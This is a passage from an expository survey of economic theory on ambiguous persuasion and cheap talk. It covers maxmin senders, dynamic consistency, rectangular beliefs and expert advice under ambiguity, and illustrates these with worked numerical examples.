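The company sells its drug under either signal, so the ambiguity does not hurt it. In other cases, the ambiguity a maxmin sender creates hurts her, because she judges her set of signals by the one that is worst for her. Beauchêne and colleagues show that she can avoid nearly all of this loss by using synonyms, which are different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of posteriors.

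Suppose that, given how the receiver responds to each message, signal 1 earns the sender 0.8 and signal 2 earns her 0.3. She prints her reports in black or green ink, according to one of two rules. Under both rules, signal 1 generates 99 percent of the reports and signal 2 generates the rest. Under the first rule, reports from signal 1 are black and those from signal 2 are green. The second rule reverses the colors.

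The receiver knows that a black report came from signal 1 if the first rule applies and from signal 2 if the second does, so it leaves him with the same two posteriors as before. A green report does too. But signal 1 generates 99% of the reports under either rule, so the sender earns 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.795.

The sender's best payoff is therefore again the height of a concave envelope. Unlike in the standard model, the receiver acts on a set of posteriors, though the sender evaluates his action at just one of them. Beauchêne and colleagues also show that, outside special cases, ambiguity helps the sender only if several messages lead to the same action.

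A sender who can use ambiguous messages may choose not to disclose everything. In a common model of advice, the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the receiver wants his action to equal the state, and the sender wants it to be somewhat higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. A sender who has commitment but can use only unambiguous signals reveals the state. If she can also leave the receiver with two possible posteriors after each message, she divides the states into equal intervals, reveals only the interval, and creates as much ambiguity as possible within it.

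### A physician who keeps to his plan

Before the test, the physician could have planned to prescribe the generic whatever the colour. This plan is worth 2.6 under either signal, while always prescribing the brand-name drug is worth 2. Yet he abandons the better plan once he sees the strip. Before the test, the generic's failure after one colour was offset by its success after the other. Once the strip has turned red, he no longer counts what would have happened after blue.

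A person is dynamically consistent if the plan that was best before a message is still best after it. Bayesians who maximise expected utility are always dynamically consistent, but maxmin decision makers may not be, because their preferences violate the sure-thing principle.

Cheng proves that the sender's gain from ambiguity disappears if the receiver chooses a plan before seeing the message and keeps to it. In that case, if both players are maxmin decision makers, no ambiguous signal gives the sender a higher payoff than her best ordinary signal.

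To see why, let a plan f give the receiver's action, possibly a random one, after each message. His expected payoff U_R(π, f) is linear in both the plan and the signal, so by the minimax theorem

max over f of min over π in Π of U_R(π, f) = min over π in Π of max over f of U_R(π, f),

where Π is the sender's set of signals, including all mixtures of them. His best plan f* is therefore also a best reply to some signal π* in the set, and the two form a saddle point. If the sender used π* alone, f* would still be optimal for him. She would lose nothing by this, because

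min over π in Π of U_S(π, f*) ≤ U_S(π*, f*),

where U_S is her own expected payoff. In the drug example, a physician who plans ahead always prescribes the generic when the company uses the coloured strips. The company sells nothing, and its best option is still the ordinary signal that works 40 percent of the time.

Cheng's assumption fits contracts that fix in advance what happens in each case, such as insurance policies. It also fits a receiver who knows he will be tempted to abandon his plan and so programs an algorithm to decide for him. It fits less well when someone simply reads a report and acts.

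The experimental evidence is mixed. Cheng cites a 2023 experiment by Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva in which many subjects updated in a dynamically consistent way. *Endogenous Ambiguity in Cheap Talk* (Kellner and Le Quement, 2017) cites a 2012 experiment in which more subjects followed a rival principle, consequentialism, which requires a choice after a message to depend only on what is still possible. An ambiguity-averse person generally has to give up one of the two principles. For example, to keep to his plan after a red strip, the physician has to take account of a blue strip he never saw.

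### Rectangular beliefs

Pahlke (2019), in *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion*, argues that a receiver can be dynamically consistent and still let the sender gain. The argument uses the receiver's beliefs about the state and the message together. In the drug example, each signal gives one such distribution, shown in the first two rows:

| | Red, ineffective | Red, effective | Blue, ineffective | Blue, effective |
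|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second signal | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Combination | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The third row takes the frequency of each colour and the meaning of red from the first signal, and the meaning of blue from the second. A set of beliefs is rectangular if it contains every combination of this kind. A physician with rectangular beliefs fears even before the test that the generic will fail whatever the colour. He therefore plans to prescribe the brand-name drug every time and keeps to this plan, so the company again sells its drug in every case. Beauchêne and colleagues had concluded that rectangularity rules out ambiguous signals altogether, but they had applied rectangularity only to beliefs about the state.

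Under the combined distribution, the generic is certain to be ineffective, although the physician's prior probability of this was 0.1. Cheng's proof fails here because the receiver's plan is now a best reply to a distribution that no ordinary signal could produce.

Dynamic consistency alone therefore doesn't settle the dispute. The sender gains nothing if a consistent receiver considers only the distributions that her signals could produce, but she may gain if he also considers combinations of them. Including the combinations is hard to defend when a physician has good evidence that nine in ten generics work, because Pahlke's physician would start to doubt this evidence on hearing that the company plans an ambiguous test.

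### Less cautious senders

The no-gain result holds for a wide class of ambiguity-averse receivers, but the sender has to be a maxmin decision maker. An example from Cheng, retold here with a bank adviser and a client, shows why. The market is equally likely to be good or bad. Shares are worth 2 to the client in a good market and −2 in a bad one, a mixed fund is worth 1.5 or −0.5, and a deposit is worth 0 either way. The adviser earns nothing if the client buys shares, 1 if the client buys the fund and 2 if the client chooses the deposit.

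Her best ordinary signal brings his probability of a bad market to 1/4 or 3/4, each half the time. He buys the fund after the encouraging message and chooses the deposit after the discouraging one, so she earns 1.5 on average.

Now suppose she adds a second signal to the set. Its encouraging message proves that the market is good, and she sends it a third of the time. Its discouraging message still leaves the probability of a bad market at 3/4. A client who knew that she was using this signal would buy shares after the encouraging message. A maxmin client who doesn't know which signal she is using can do no better than his original plan. (Some other plans do equally well, and he takes the one she prefers.)

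The adviser then earns 1.5 if the first signal is used and about 1.67 if the second is. A maxmin adviser counts only the 1.5 and sees no gain, but an adviser who gives the second signal any weight is better off.

Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, show when such gains are possible. The sender needs a set of signals that average out to one whose recommendations the receiver would follow, and both players must agree that some signals in the set are better than others. If she can split her best ordinary signal in this way, both she and the receiver benefit, as long as she is not too ambiguity averse. Nobody benefits if the receiver has only two actions, so the drug company can't profit from ambiguity when the physician keeps to his plan, whatever the company's attitude to ambiguity.

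### When the prior is ambiguous too

The outcome is less clear when the players start with a set of priors. A revised version of Cheng's paper uses the same minimax argument to extend the no-gain result to this case for any number of states and actions, even if the two players have different sets. But Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, explains that this argument doesn't carry over.

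The receiver's plan may now be a best reply only to a mixture of several priors, each paired with a different signal. Suppose it is a best reply to an even mixture of two pairs, signal 1 with a prior of 0.2 for state A and signal 2 with a prior of 0.4. Signal 1 then generates a third of the messages in state A (0.2/0.6) but four-sevenths of those in state B (0.8/1.4). Mixing the two signals gives each of them the same weight in both states, so no mixture can reproduce these unequal shares. The sender may therefore have no single signal that can replace the whole set.

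Cheng closes this gap only for two states, two actions and a set of priors that both players share. In that case, some mixture of the sender's signals gives a receiver who follows its recommendations the same payoff under every prior, and he is willing to follow them. Whether ambiguous signals can help a maxmin sender in larger games with an ambiguous prior is still open.

### Vague language that helps both sides

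Without commitment, the sender must be willing to use her ambiguous language after she learns the state. Kellner and Le Quement study this problem in the model of advice described above, where the sender wants an action b above the state. In an ordinary cheap-talk equilibrium, she reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. If b is 0.1, the most she can convey is whether the state is below or above 0.3. The receiver then chooses the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When the state is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is equally far from both actions, so she has no reason to move the boundary.

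Now suppose she privately draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. She moves the boundary up to 0.4 and splits the lower interval at 0.35. If the ball is red, she says "low, A" for states below 0.35 and "low, B" for states between 0.35 and 0.4. If it is blue, she swaps the two messages. She splits the upper interval at 0.85 and does the same there.

After "low, A", the receiver can't tell how likely it is that the state is in the small upper part of the interval. An action of 0.25 gives him the same expected loss in both parts, about 0.016. A lower action would raise his loss in the upper part, and a higher one would raise it in the lower part, so he chooses 0.25 instead of the 0.2 he would choose without the ambiguity. In the upper interval, he chooses 0.75 instead of 0.7. When the state is 0.4, the sender wants 0.5, which is equally far from 0.25 and 0.75, so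 0.4 can be the new boundary.

The sender's expected loss falls from about 0.041 to 0.026, and the receiver's from 0.031 to 0.026. The receiver now chooses actions that are 0.05 too high on average, but the better-placed boundary more than makes up for this. Kellner and Le Quement prove that for every ordinary equilibrium in which messages affect the action, there is an ambiguous one that both players prefer. When b is between 1/4 and 1/3, ordinary cheap talk conveys nothing, but an ambiguous equilibrium can still be informative and benefit the sender, and it can also benefit the receiver when b is below about 0.28.

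These gains depend on the same assumption as the drug company's. Given the sender's new language, the receiver would do better to plan on actions of 0.2 and 0.7. But if he kept to this plan, a sender who learned the state was 0.4 would say "high", since 0.7 is closer to 0.5 than 0.2 is, and the boundary would move back to 0.3. Pahlke shows that rectangular beliefs can make the receiver consistent here as well.

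The sender can also use the urn without conveying anything about the state. Her messages then only raise the receiver's action, which helps her and hurts him. A receiver who foresaw this would refuse to listen, but he would choose to listen in the equilibria that benefit both players.

*Ambiguous Cheap Talk* (Li 2022) shows that ambiguity sometimes improves communication even when the receiver is dynamically consistent. The ambiguity is in the distribution of the state, not in the sender's language. In the extreme case, the receiver knows nothing about this distribution and always chooses the midpoint of the interval the sender reports. If low states are more common, this action is higher than the one he would choose if he knew the distribution, so it is closer to what the sender wants.

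### Two people who agree but need a third message

Ambiguity about the state can also make communication harder. Kellner and Le Quement's *Modes of ambiguous communication* studies two maxmin players with two states, two actions and an ambiguous prior. Suppose a specialist sees a patient's test score and advises a family doctor, who decides whether to treat. They have the same preferences and consider treating a healthy patient as bad as not treating an ill one. Scores run from 0 to 1, with density 2s at score s if the patient is ill and 2 − 2s if the patient is healthy. The prior probability of illness can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

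The specialist wants the doctor to treat if the score is above 0.75 and not to treat if it is below 0.25. For scores in between, each decision looks bad under some prior, so she would rather toss a coin. With only two messages, she could say "treat" or "don't treat" according to the toss.

The doctor won't follow this advice, even though he and the specialist want the same thing. After "don't treat", his probability of illness is about 0.58 under the highest prior and 0.13 under the lowest, so he tosses a coin to decide whether to treat. The specialist has already hedged, but the doctor's updating rule doesn't account for this. Adding a third message, "unclear", solves the problem because the specialist then sends "don't treat" only when the score is low. If the prior were known to lie between 0.3 and 0.7, two messages would be enough.

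In some cases, a sender with two messages can get the decisions she wants from a receiver whose preferences differ somewhat from hers, but not from one who shares them. Kellner and Le Quement call this the Doppelgänger paradox. The paradox does not occur when the prior is known.

A little ambiguity can also make communication possible. When the sender's and receiver's preferences are slightly too far apart for cheap talk under a known prior, there is in some cases an equilibrium in which the receiver takes one action after the first message and randomises after the second. The sender does better in this equilibrium than with babbling under every prior in the set, but the receiver may do worse.

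### Experts who can't be heard

In *Expert-based Knowledge* (Colo 2021), ambiguity blocks part of the communication between an expert and a policymaker, however small their disagreement. The expert knows the probability that a virus is very contagious and reports to the policymaker, who has no prior over the possible probabilities. The policymaker chooses a level of restrictions between 0 and 1. The ideal level is 1 if the virus is very contagious and 0 if it is not, and his loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the ideal one. The expert wants slightly stricter measures than the policymaker does.

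If a maxmin policymaker learns that the probability is in some interval, he acts as if it were the value in that interval closest to 1/2, where even his best choice has the highest expected loss. After "between 0.6 and 0.8" he sets restrictions at 0.6, and after "above 0.8" he sets them at 0.8. An expert who believes that the probability is 0.8, or slightly less, therefore says "above 0.8". The same happens at any boundary above 1/2, so she can't convey any distinctions between probabilities in that range.

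When the reported interval lies below 1/2, the policymaker acts as if the probability were at the top of it, which suits an expert who wants stricter measures. If the expert wants restrictions only 0.01 higher than he does, she can tell him which 0.02-wide interval contains the probability when it is below 0.48. From 0.48 upward, she always sends the same message. A Bayesian policymaker who thought all probabilities equally likely would receive at most seven different messages, but he could learn more about high probabilities because the top two intervals would start at about 0.51 and 0.74.

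This blockage arises only if the policymaker fears both restricting too much and restricting too little. If a very contagious virus is so harmful that a higher probability of one always leaves him worse off, the expert can convey distinctions over the whole range. Colo suggests that this is why experts who called for the strictest measures against COVID-19 lost influence as the pandemic went on. Early on, policymakers mainly feared the virus, but later many also feared restricting too much.
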